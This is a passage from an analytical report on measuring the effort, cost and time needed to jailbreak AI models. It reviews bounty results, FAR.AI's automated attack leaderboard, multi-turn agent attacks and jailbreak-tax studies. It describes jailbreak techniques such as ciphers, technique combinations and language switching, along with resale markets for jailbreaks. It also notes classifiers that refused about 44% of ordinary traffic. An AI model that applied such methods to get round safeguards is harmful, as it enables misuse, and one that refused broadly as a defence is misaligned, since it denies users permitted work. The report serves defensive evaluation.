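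Differences in skill make the problem worse. Suppose that only three of the 183 participants could ever have broken the system, and that each would need 50 hours on average. Those three worked about 49 hours in total, so the expected number of breaks was slightly under one, and the chance of no breaks was about 37%. In this example, a result that seems to show an average of at least 1,000 hours would occur more than a third of the time, even though an expert needs only 50 hours on average to break the system.

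Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 for each estimated hour, which gives some idea of who took part. Some people do this work for interest or reputation, but specialists with well-paid alternatives had little financial reason to spend a month on it. A crowd of 183 people does bring more varied ideas than a single expert repeating his favourite methods. This is a reason to run both kinds of test, but it doesn't justify converting between crowd hours and expert hours.

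Anthropic also could not have sold the system in this test, because its classifiers would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A developer can always increase the hours attackers need by refusing more requests, in the extreme case all of them, so an hours figure needs to be reported with the refusal rate.

### A public demonstration and a second round

In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to spend a week trying to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another to be a borderline case, and paid the four winners a total of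 $55,000.

The 3,700 hours produced either one break or four (one per 925 hours), depending on the definition of "universal". Both counts are too small to give a precise average. One break in 3,700 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of anywhere from about 660 to well over 100,000 hours per break.

Anthropic pointed out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal service it could have watched for people who kept setting them off and repaired the weak points. These are good reasons to expect a real attacker to need longer, although a real attacker would not have to stop after seven days.

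Cunningham and colleagues tested four later versions of the classifiers, with maximum bounties of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. They asked for answers to eight questions, again with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and classed any attack that answered more than five as a high-risk vulnerability. The oldest version had one classifier for requests and one for answers. The next used a single "exchange" classifier that reads each answer together with its request. The third screened everything with a classifier that takes little compute and sent suspicious cases to a better one. The production version did the screening with signals from inside the guarded model.

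| System | Effort | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 queries | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 queries | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 queries | 5 | None with the detail of an unguarded model |
| Production version | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | 1, after 30 hours | 0 |

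Because the systems received unequal effort, Cunningham and colleagues compare vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The production version has the lowest rate, at 0.005, against 0.019 for the oldest version. But its rate is based on a single vulnerability in 198,000 queries, which is weak evidence for a ranking. One vulnerability or none would turn up in that many queries about 48% of the time if the production version were as weak as the two-stage system, and about 12% of the time if it were as weak as the oldest version. The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. If the rates were the same, a gap that large in their favour would appear less than 5% of the time.

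Testers found no universal jailbreak of the production version in 1,736 hours. By the rule of three, this implies a rate below about one per 580 hours, a weaker guarantee than the one for the 2025 prototype. The guarantee is weaker because Anthropic paid for fewer hours of testing, and it isn't evidence that the newer system is less secure. A company could raise its "hours without a break" by recruiting more testers without improving the safeguard, so the figure is easy to game.

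The times in the last column are also flawed because they are self-reported and, like Holm's timings of network attacks, leave out the hours of everyone who tried and failed. The production test averaged about 114 queries an hour. If the same pace held for the oldest version, its 695,000 queries took roughly 6,100 hours, or about 1,500 hours for each of the four universal jailbreaks. A buyer who cannot tell in advance who is skilled, and pays everyone by the hour, would therefore pay for about 1,500 hours per universal jailbreak, even though one skilled person may need 27.

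The bounty also missed attackers who could do better. Its participants sent the two-stage system 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Davies likewise said his team had found attacks on Anthropic's classifiers and worked with the company to fix them.

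### Who would buy a jailbreak

OpenAI publishes the rewards for its biology bounties but not the hours participants spend. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the program's questions without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. Applicants needed experience in AI testing, security, or chemical and biological risk, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty*. The next spring, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 reward but cut the number of questions to five.

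OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced in July that the programme would continue privately and that the reward for a universal jailbreak was now $50,000. This applied to the new model, GPT-5.6, and to GPT-5.5, for which the reward had been $25,000 since April. The reward for breaking GPT-5.5 therefore doubled, though OpenAI announced no change to the model's defences. OpenAI may have wanted more testers, or may have found $25,000 too little to interest good ones. Neither reason would make the reward a measure of how hard the model is to break.

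Exploit prices also change for such reasons, but jailbreaks and exploits differ in who else might buy them. In the section on bounties, an unclaimed reward *R* was weak evidence that iPhones were secure, because a team could sell its attack elsewhere for a larger sum *V*. For biological misuse, *V* is probably small. Governments buy iPhone exploits to get into other people's phones, and a jailbreak gives them only a model's answers. Few people would want those answers, and selling to them would be a serious crime.

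Free open models also limit what a buyer would pay for a jailbreak. The Institute cites outside estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. Someone who can remove an open model's refusals would pay to jailbreak the newest closed model only for its extra ability, and only until open models catch up.

A jailbreak is also a poor purchase. The developer of a hosted model can change the safeguard for every user at once, so there is no equivalent of an n-day, a known flaw that still works on unpatched systems. Each use of the jailbreak also passes through the developer's computers, where a monitor may notice it. The ability to find new jailbreaks lasts longer, so a serious buyer would do better to hire the person who found the prompt than to buy the prompt.

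If outside offers are this low, an unclaimed biology reward should be better evidence of a strong safeguard than Apple's unclaimed millions, provided that capable people tried to win it. OpenAI's terms make it hard to check whether they did. A non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding in the GPT-5.5 programme, so outsiders learn whether anyone won, or how many people failed, only if OpenAI tells them. Secrecy also deters researchers who mainly want to be known for the break. Under the 2025 and April 2026 terms, only the first universal jailbreak earned the full sum, so an expert who expected strong competition had reason to value the reward at much less than that.

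Cyber jailbreaks probably have a more active market than biology jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak that leaves the model's hacking ability intact would be useful to criminals, and to exploit developers whom the companies have not approved for fuller access. An expert who needs six hours to make one could sell it for less than OpenAI's biology reward and still be well paid. If a company offered $50,000 for a cyber jailbreak and nobody claimed it, someone might still have made one and sold it to another buyer.

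## Dollar cost of an automated search for jailbreaks

Human testers are expensive and their methods vary from team to team, so FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, built a fixed set of attacks that a program can run against any model. Its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, ranks models by how much an attacker with the same program would spend to find one universal jailbreak.

### Three stages and a 75% bar

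Each attack combines several jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 67 techniques on FAR.AI's list allow more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. FAR.AI ran all 1,500 against Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

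The test set has 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying every candidate on every request with four models would take 2.16 million attempts, so FAR.AI tested in stages. For each model and domain, it first tried every candidate on 8 requests and kept those that succeeded on at least 4. It tried those on 24 new requests and again kept the ones that succeeded on at least half. It then tried the remaining candidates on all 72 requests, and counted a candidate as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. The first stage takes 240,000 attempts and rejects few universal jailbreaks, because a candidate that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing it.

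Of the 1,000 random candidates, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, so an attacker who draws at random should expect to need about 16 draws to find one. FAR.AI divided its spending by the number of jailbreaks it found, which gave $58 each. In the notation of the economics section, an attempt *a* cost about $3.65 and the chance of success *q* was 6.3%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 candidates succeeded, so an attacker should expect to need about 56 draws at roughly $5 each, or $278 per jailbreak.

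| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random draws | Expected draws per jailbreak | Average cost per jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 16 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 56 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than 333 | more than $14,200 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than 333 | more than $14,200 | 0 |

Chance does not explain the gap between Grok and Gemini, because their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (about 13 to 20 draws for Grok and about 35 to 88 for Gemini). An outside ranking also has the same models at the top and bottom. In August 2026, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its security leaderboard.

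FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result. It claims that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested", but $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and FAR.AI found no biology jailbreak for Grok.

The leaderboard's most direct evidence of hardening is that the expert's candidates included 10 universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Because the attacks stayed the same, these results are good evidence that xAI strengthened its biology safeguards and little else. The same comparison isn't possible for Anthropic or OpenAI because their previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also scored zero.

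### A modelled attacker

FAR.AI's average includes money an attacker would not spend, since he needs one jailbreak and not 63. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who works on one domain, tests candidates one at a time and stops at the first that succeeds. His cost is roughly

price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

The price per attempt depends on the number of tokens and what the developer charges for them. The number of candidates depends on how common working jailbreaks are, and the number of attempts per candidate depends on how carefully the attacker checks. In the model, the attacker tests each candidate on 8 requests and, if it succeeds on at least half, continues to a total of 103 requests. That is the smallest sample that can distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one, with a 5% chance of accepting a candidate at 75% and a 20% chance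 of rejecting one at 85%.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in 10 passes the screen, and one in 20 passes both tests. The attacker makes 8 attempts on every candidate and 95 more on each one that passes the screen, an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate. He tries 20 candidates on average to find one that passes both tests, so he pays 0.05 × 17.5 × 20 = $17.50. If he skipped the screen and made all 103 attempts on every candidate, he would pay $103.

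The model then multiplies this cost by a correction for near-duplicates. Timm and colleagues measure the similarity of two candidates by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either, leaving out any technique common to the whole pool. If *n* successful candidates are equally good and every pair has similarity *ρ*, the correction is

1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*

With 10 successes and a similarity of 0.2, it is 2.8, and the $17.50 becomes $49.

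This correction is hard to justify for an attacker who draws at random. If 10 of 200 candidates work, the attacker needs about 20 draws to find one, whether or not the 10 resemble each other. Similarity matters more for how long the jailbreaks last, because a developer who fixes a shared weakness may disable all 10 at once. The correction also shrinks the differences in estimated cost between weak models. If 20 candidates worked instead of 10, the number of draws would halve, but the correction would rise from 2.8 to 4.8, so the estimated cost would fall by only 14%.

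The modelled costs differ from the averages for these reasons, and because the model also discounts candidates that barely qualify. A candidate with a measured success rate of exactly 75% has only about a one-in-three chance of passing the modelled check. The modelled cost ranges from $102 in chemistry to $206 in cyber for Grok, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. Neither has an estimate for biology. Grok is still the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, because both methods start from the same test results and Grok's jailbreaks are more common and cost less per attempt. But Gemini's median modelled cost across domains is only 2.4 times Grok's, compared with 4.8 times for the averages.

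The ranking of domains is less stable. FAR.AI's launch post lists cyber as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24, but cyber has the highest of the model's four domain estimates. Either many of the cyber jailbreaks were similar to one another, or many barely qualified as jailbreaks.

The dollar figures also depend heavily on how the attacker tests jailbreaks. Gemini's median cost is $3,300 if the attacker skips the screen and $285 if they screen on 3 requests. Raising the required success rate lowers the modelled cost because a stricter test needs fewer attempts to confirm, but a real attacker would have to search longer for a more reliable jailbreak. The ranking of models stayed the same under every such change, so it deserves more trust than the dollar figures.

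### What the $14,200 covers

The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are censored because none of 1,000 random draws succeeded. By the rule of three, the success rate is below 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, so an attacker should expect to need more than 333 draws. At the $3.65 to $5 that a draw cost against Grok and Gemini, 333 draws would cost $1,200 to $1,700. For 333 draws to cost $14,200, each would have to cost about $43, nearly 12 times as much as against Grok.

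The $14,200 bound comes from the attacker model and does not seem to be specific to any one safeguard. It is the same for all 12 combinations of model and domain where the search found no jailbreak, including biology for Grok and Gemini, although a draw cost more against Gemini. It is also the same whether or not the attacker screens candidates. But by the formula, screening should cut the bound about thirteenfold when every candidate fails the screen, because the attacker then pays for 8 attempts on each instead of 103.

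FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaking models varies "over a hundredfold" compares an average from one method with a bound from another. Counting draws from the pool of candidate jailbreaks avoids this problem. By that measure, the two strongest models were at least 21 times as hard to break as Grok and at least 6 times as hard as Gemini. The true ratios could be much larger, or the pool may contain no jailbreak that works on the two strongest models.

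The bound also describes an attacker who chooses candidates blindly. When the expert chose them, without tailoring them to any model, 77% were universal against Grok and 46% against Gemini, so the expected number of draws fell from 16 to 1.3 for Grok and from 56 to 2.2 for Gemini. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* makes clear that the $58 and $278 count only the fees for using the models, and Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Two hours of a specialist's time, at the $200 an hour assumed earlier in the report, would cost more than either figure.

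FAR.AI excluded every method that adjusts an attack after seeing how the target responds. Timm and colleagues concede that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, though they cost much more to run. Human specialists constantly adapt their attacks in this way. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with no finds on the leaderboard. If a specialist took 10 hours to find such a jailbreak, at $200 an hour, it would have cost $2,000, about a seventh of the supposed $14,200 minimum. Schechter's cost to break is the cost of the cheapest method available to anyone, so the $14,200 is not a lower bound on it.

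### What the grader missed

An AI model graded every answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and whether it contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. FAR.AI's testers labelled 600 answers by hand to check the grader, which had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes.

These misses make the 75% bar much higher than it looks. If they fall evenly across requests, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests scores about 69% and fails, and a jailbreak has to work on about 98% to pass. In biology, the grader missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67%. The misses can't have fallen quite that evenly, because 10 candidates passed in biology against Grok 4.3. Grok and Gemini also blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests before the model produced anything, which is evidence of real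 protection. Still, the zeros in the table for universal biology jailbreaks against these two models are weaker evidence of protection than they appear.

Nobody knows how often the grader misses successes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The hand-labelled sample included 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none was a real success. That suggests there were few successes to miss, but these models are earlier than the two on the leaderboard.

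The grader did not check whether answers were correct, so Timm and colleagues' figures measure the cost of getting detailed answers, not useful ones. They do cite research suggesting that jailbreaking reduces accuracy less in more capable models. The ranking also does not account for how many harmless requests a model refuses.

### Time to the first jailbreak

An average dollar cost is of little use for a model that was never jailbroken. Survival analysis, which the section on time-to-exploit described for software flaws, handles such cases directly, and *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied it to AI agents. The paper tested 44 harmful tasks in four wordings each, or 176 in all. For each one, an automated attacker built from AI models writes a plan and pursues it for up to ten messages, adjusting to the agent's replies. If the plan fails, the attacker tries another,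 stopping after the first success or the tenth plan. The time to the first jailbreak is measured as the number of plans tried.

The discovery curve shows the share of tasks the attacker has completed after each plan. Talokar and colleagues calculate it with the Kaplan–Meier estimator. If *d*ₖ tasks fall to plan *k* and *n*ₖ tasks were still unbroken before it, the share still unbroken after *s* plans is the product, for every plan *k* up to *s*, of

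1 − *d*ₖ/*n*ₖ

Suppose the first plan breaks 20 of 100 tasks and the second breaks 16 of the remaining 80. The unbroken share is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the curve has reached 36%. A simple count gives the same answer here because every unbroken task went through all ten plans. The estimator would give a different answer if testers had given up on some tasks earlier.

Talokar and colleagues summarise the curve with restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD), the sum of the curve's heights after each of the ten plans. It runs from 0, if no plan succeeds on any task, to 10, if the first plan succeeds on every task. If two agents each complete 40% of the tasks, one always on the first plan and the other always on the tenth, the first scores 10 × 0.4 = 4 and the second scores 0.4.

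Within ten plans, the attacker got Alibaba's Qwen3-Next to complete 85% of the harmful tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 about 68%, Gemini 3 Flash 60%, GPT-5.1 44% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 29%. The order is the same by RMJD score. Talokar and colleagues also graded how much of each task the agent carried out. When they allowed only five plans, this score fell by about 7% for the three weaker agents and by 13% for the two stronger ones. Later plans were still working against the stronger agents, so a ten-plan limit understates their vulnerability the most.

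Trying more than one language had a similar effect. With GPT-5.1, the attacker succeeded on 44% of tasks in English and at most 53% in any of the other six languages, but 77% of tasks succeeded in at least one language. An attacker who can switch languages has seven sets of ten plans, and the English curve covers only one of them. Talokar and colleagues also estimated hazard ratios, which compare the chance that the next plan succeeds in one language with the chance in English for the same task. No language was consistently easier. Urdu was easier than English with Gemini 3 Flash (95% interval 1.18 to 2.08), while Telugu was harder with Qwen3-Next (0.44 to 0.74).

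The most useful experiment for measuring hardening changed only the defence. Talokar and colleagues added a short safety instruction to Qwen3-Next and ran the same attacker again in English with a limit of five plans. The agent carried out 39% less harmful work, and its score on harmless tasks fell by 6%. A separate filter meant to catch malicious prompts reduced the harmful work by only 4%. The first section called this kind of on-and-off comparison the cleanest test of a measure, but few of the dollar or hour figures for AI models come from one.

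### What each metric holds fixed

FAR.AI tests every model against the same 1,500 candidate jailbreaks and counts one as a success only if it works on most requests in a domain, so its result measures how hard it is to find a reusable jailbreak. Talokar and colleagues fix the attacker and its budget but let each attack adapt to the target, and they measure how soon it succeeds at a particular task. Their approach is closer to a real attack, but its results depend on which models play the attacker. When they used weaker models to write the plans and play the other roles, the harm score for the same agent fell from about 70% to 59%, mostly because of the weaker plan writer.

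The ranking of agents can also change with the attack. When Talokar and colleagues gave each agent a single harmful instruction, Gemini 3 Flash did the most harmful work, at 46%, compared with 35% for Qwen3-Next. With the full attacker, Qwen3-Next rose to 73% and Gemini 3 Flash to only 51%.

Counting plans, like counting turns in *ExploitBench*, gives a measure that doesn't depend on developers' prices. But plans vary in cost, because one that runs into refusals can take ten messages, while a successful one may take three.

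FAR.AI's results can also be expressed as a discovery curve, which gives the chance of finding at least one jailbreak within a given number of draws and avoids the doubtful $14,200 because it needs no assumption about prices. If each random draw succeeds against Grok 6.3% of the time, the chance within ten draws is 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or 48%. The same chance is 17% for Gemini and at most about 3% for each of the two models with no finds. Summing each curve over ten draws gives restricted means of 2.9 for Grok, 0.9 for Gemini and at most 0.16 for each of the other two. These figures describe only random draws from FAR.AI's pool.

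FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release, but its July figures predate GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker that covers newer models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. Each figure is in effect one point on a discovery curve. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so a curve that looks flat after 15 attacks may still rise with many more.

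## Whether jailbreak effort can be compared across models

People who compare models by jailbreak effort rely mainly on the size of the gaps, such as the 40-fold rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours that the UK government measured and the hundredfold spread in cost that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported. Two competent testers might differ by a factor of two or three, but a factor of 40 or 100 seems too large to be explained by differences between testers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team at the AI Security Institute did the timing, calls the rise real progress.

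Developers can also act on a measure of effort more easily than on a pass mark. The Institute has broken every system it tested, so all of them would fail a pass mark, and a developer could not use the result to see whether its last fix had helped. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) similarly argues against quoting an attack's success rate after a fixed number of tries, because that hides how much computing the attack needed. Timm and colleagues claim only that their dollar costs allow a relative comparison, not that every attacker would face the same costs.

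In their own data, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 3.5 times as hard to break as Grok 4.5 for an attacker who combined techniques at random, but only 1.7 times as hard for an experienced tester who chose them. The two attackers' success rates across models and domains still had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the order of models seems to depend less on the attacker than the size of the gaps between them does.

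A 40-fold gap is therefore strong evidence only if the attackers had about the same knowledge. In the Institute's comparison they did not, because the 10-minute attack used a published weakness.

### Testers who learn, and the access they get

Testers improve from one year to the next, so comparisons over time tend to understate progress, as the Institute's probably did. When models are tested in the same month, learning can distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose a team tests three models, spending 20 hours building a tool for the first and 2 hours adapting it to each of the three. It would report 22 hours for the first model and 2 hours for each of the others, so the ranking would depend on which model it attacked first. *Risk Under Pressure* found that attackers can also develop an attack on a substitute model and transfer it to a larger one at a lower cost, so the figure for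 the larger model may leave out some of the work. Testers can account for learning by splitting the team so that each half starts with a different model, and by attacking older models again with the new tools.

Access is a harder problem because companies control how much testers get. A tester with more access than a real attacker will probably succeed sooner, so the measured time is a cautious estimate for that model but a poor basis for ranking models. If one company lets testers see its classifier's scores and another offers only an ordinary customer's account, the first company's model will look weaker. Testing every model with a customer's access, and reporting anything learned with extra access separately, would fix this.

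### Copies, patches and bans

Once someone finds a jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort. If a jailbreak took 40 hours to find and 200 people use it before the developer fixes it, the search averages 12 minutes per user. If only two people use it, the average is 20 hours. Exploit sellers have a reason to keep their work secret, since an exploit sells for much less once it is exposed, but many people who find jailbreaks post them.

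A developer can fix a hosted model for all its users at once, if it knows about the jailbreak. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them word for word because they expected companies to have patched the widely shared versions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in AI Frontiers that companies can usually fix a jailbreak they know about, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. The hours spent finding a jailbreak don't measure how long copies of it keep working, so a test report needs both figures.

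*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that accounts for attackers copying each other's jailbreaks. Testers may use anything a real attacker could get, including jailbreaks shared on social media or sold on black markets, and they keep working after the model's release. A leaked jailbreak lowers the measured effort as soon as the testers find it.

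Most timed tests also leave out account bans, which would slow a real attacker down. Clymer and colleagues would tell testers when a ban would have happened and add a time penalty, because actually banning them would waste their time and make the results erratic. A separate team would set the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the company's identity checks. If a jailbreak takes 10 hours and would have led to six bans, each with a 5-hour penalty, the corrected figure is 40 hours.

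The test needs a similar correction for patching. A tester with a universal jailbreak can get answers to every request on the list in an afternoon, while a real attacker may want only a few answers a day and may lose the jailbreak to a patch overnight. In the example, the developer therefore patches jailbreaks during the test, either every 24 hours or after three successful requests, whichever comes first.

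### Attackers who go elsewhere

Timm and colleagues warn that someone refused by one model can "shop around" for another. Open-weight models are an obvious choice, and according to the summary of Davies's talk, they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

This objection limits what the jailbreak effort for a single model can show, but comparable figures for several models would help to answer it. Suppose model A can do 80% of some dangerous set of tasks and takes 100 hours to jailbreak, model B can do 70% and takes 2 hours, and an open model can do 60% and takes a few minutes. An attacker who needs 70% can jailbreak B in 2 hours, whatever A's developer does. Doubling A's time to 200 hours affects only attackers who need something B can't do.

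The AI Security Institute accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse. The cost of building a system with a given ability has fallen quickly, so it becomes steadily harder to ensure that every such system has good defences. But strong defences on the most capable systems can delay cheap access to dangerous abilities, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. The Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". On this view, the effort needed to break the best model matters most while no other model can do the same things.

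### Whether a jailbroken model gives good answers

An attacker may spend hours on a jailbreak and get poor answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with harmless questions, because few people can judge whether instructions for a bomb are any good. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, broke the refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

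(accuracy without restrictions − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without restrictions

The jailbreak tax is the proportional drop in a model's accuracy when it is jailbroken. Jailbroken accuracy is measured only on the questions the model answers. If a model gets 80% right without restrictions and 20% when jailbroken, the tax is 75%.

Some jailbreaks barely reduce a model's accuracy, while methods that heavily rewrote the request reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%. Two attacks can therefore take the same time and get past refusals equally often, yet give the attacker very different amounts of help. Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken.

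Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached the opposite conclusion about capability. They tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers, on five sets of mainly biological questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest Anthropic model tested, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort.

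The two results can both be right. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, and Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. A more capable model can therefore recover the performance lost to ciphers. But rewriting a question can remove information the model needs, which even a more capable model could not recover. Nikolić and colleagues also tested older models, mostly from Meta's Llama 3.1 family.

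For current models, the newer evidence deserves more weight. Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic, which would gain from showing that jailbreaks ruin a model's answers, so their advice not to rely on the tax in safety arguments runs against the company's interest. The tax still exists, however. Across all the models, jailbroken versions lost 21.8% of their accuracy on graduate-level science questions, compared with 12.0% on questions that mostly test recall. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, Opus 4.6 lost 40%.

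If the jailbreak tax (the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken) differs between models, the same number of hours won't yield equally useful answers. Comparisons should therefore use the time needed to get answers about as accurate as an unguarded model's, a standard the Institute already uses in some of its comparisons.

### From hours to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes safety cases based on a model's lack of dangerous abilities from those based on defences. Jailbreak effort matters for the second kind, and Clymer and colleagues show how to use it to estimate harm.

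Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts estimate how many such attempts occur each year, how long attackers persist, how much damage a success causes, and how the chance of success grows with time, both without an AI assistant and with an unguarded one. The testers supply *E*(*r*), the time it takes to get past the safeguards for *r* requests. If a novice makes *Q* requests a week, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* weeks with an unguarded assistant and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) weeks with a guarded one. The model assumes that the same answers bring the same chance of success:

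*p*(guarded, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) weeks) = *p*(unguarded, after *r*/*Q* weeks)

These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. A novice makes 10 requests a week, and testers need 8 hours, a fifth of a working week, to get each one past the safeguards. Ten requests then take one week without safeguards and three weeks with them, so a novice who works for 12 weeks with safeguards gets only as far as he would have in 4 weeks without them. Without safeguards, his chance of success is zero for the first 2 weeks and reaches 1% after 4 weeks, 3% after 10, 4% after 12 and 10% after 30.

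| Weeks the attacker will spend | Attackers a year | Chance without an assistant | Chance with an unguarded assistant | Chance with a guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 | 30 | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 30 | 20 | 2% | 10% | 3% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.7 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

The unguarded assistant adds 3 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.2. If each success does $10 million of damage, the safeguards reduce the added harm from $30 million a year to $2 million. The safeguards leave the 50 least patient attackers with no chance of success and slow down the rest.

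Now suppose the testers find a universal jailbreak in 7 hours and it keeps working. The attacker spends those 7 hours only once, which is less than a fifth of a week. With linear interpolation between the given chances, the expected number of successes is 3.6, almost the same as with no safeguards. In this example, a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours does very little for public safety. If novices needed 20 times as long as the specialists, or 140 hours, the number would be 2.5. Making attackers repeat the work reduces harm most, so the measurement should include patching and bans.

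Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It suits harms that take weeks and many requests to cause. In their simulation, the risk passed the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer who could respond within one month had time to act. If a few answers are enough to cause serious damage, the developer would not have that time.

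### What two test reports must share

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two requirements for comparing the success rates of attacks. The two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. Both requirements also apply to effort measured in hours or dollars. To make jailbreak effort comparable, a test report would have to specify seven things, and the table shows how three published tests handled them.

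| Condition | AI Security Institute, 10 minutes and 7 hours | Anthropic's public demonstration | Timm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | In-house specialists | 339 members of the public | 1,500 fixed candidates, no adapting |
| Access | Agreed with each company | Instant grading, classifiers unchanged | Paid access, some settings differ |
| Requests | Biological misuse | 8 questions on chemical weapons | 360 requests in five domains |
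| Success bar | A "high rate" of compliance | All 8 questions | 75% of a domain's requests |
| Stopping rule | First universal jailbreak | Seven days | End of the candidate list |
| Failures | None | Everyone's hours counted | Lower bound |
| Date | Systems released six months apart, 2024–25 | February 2025 | Weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026 |

Figures from different columns cannot be compared, but comparisons within the last column are fairly safe. Timm and colleagues capped some models' answers at a shorter length, but the cap cut off fewer than 0.1% of them. In the first stage, they ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak, and still found nothing.

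A model can look easier to jailbreak than it is if the test includes requests that its developer's policy doesn't clearly prohibit. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one set of supposedly harmful requests and found that only one of the 10 about political activities clearly broke the developer's policy.

The success bar depends on who judges. If a judge catches a share *TPR* of real successes and wrongly passes a share *FPR* of failures, an attack with a true success rate *α* will appear to succeed at a rate of

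*TPR* × *α* + *FPR* × (1 − *α*)

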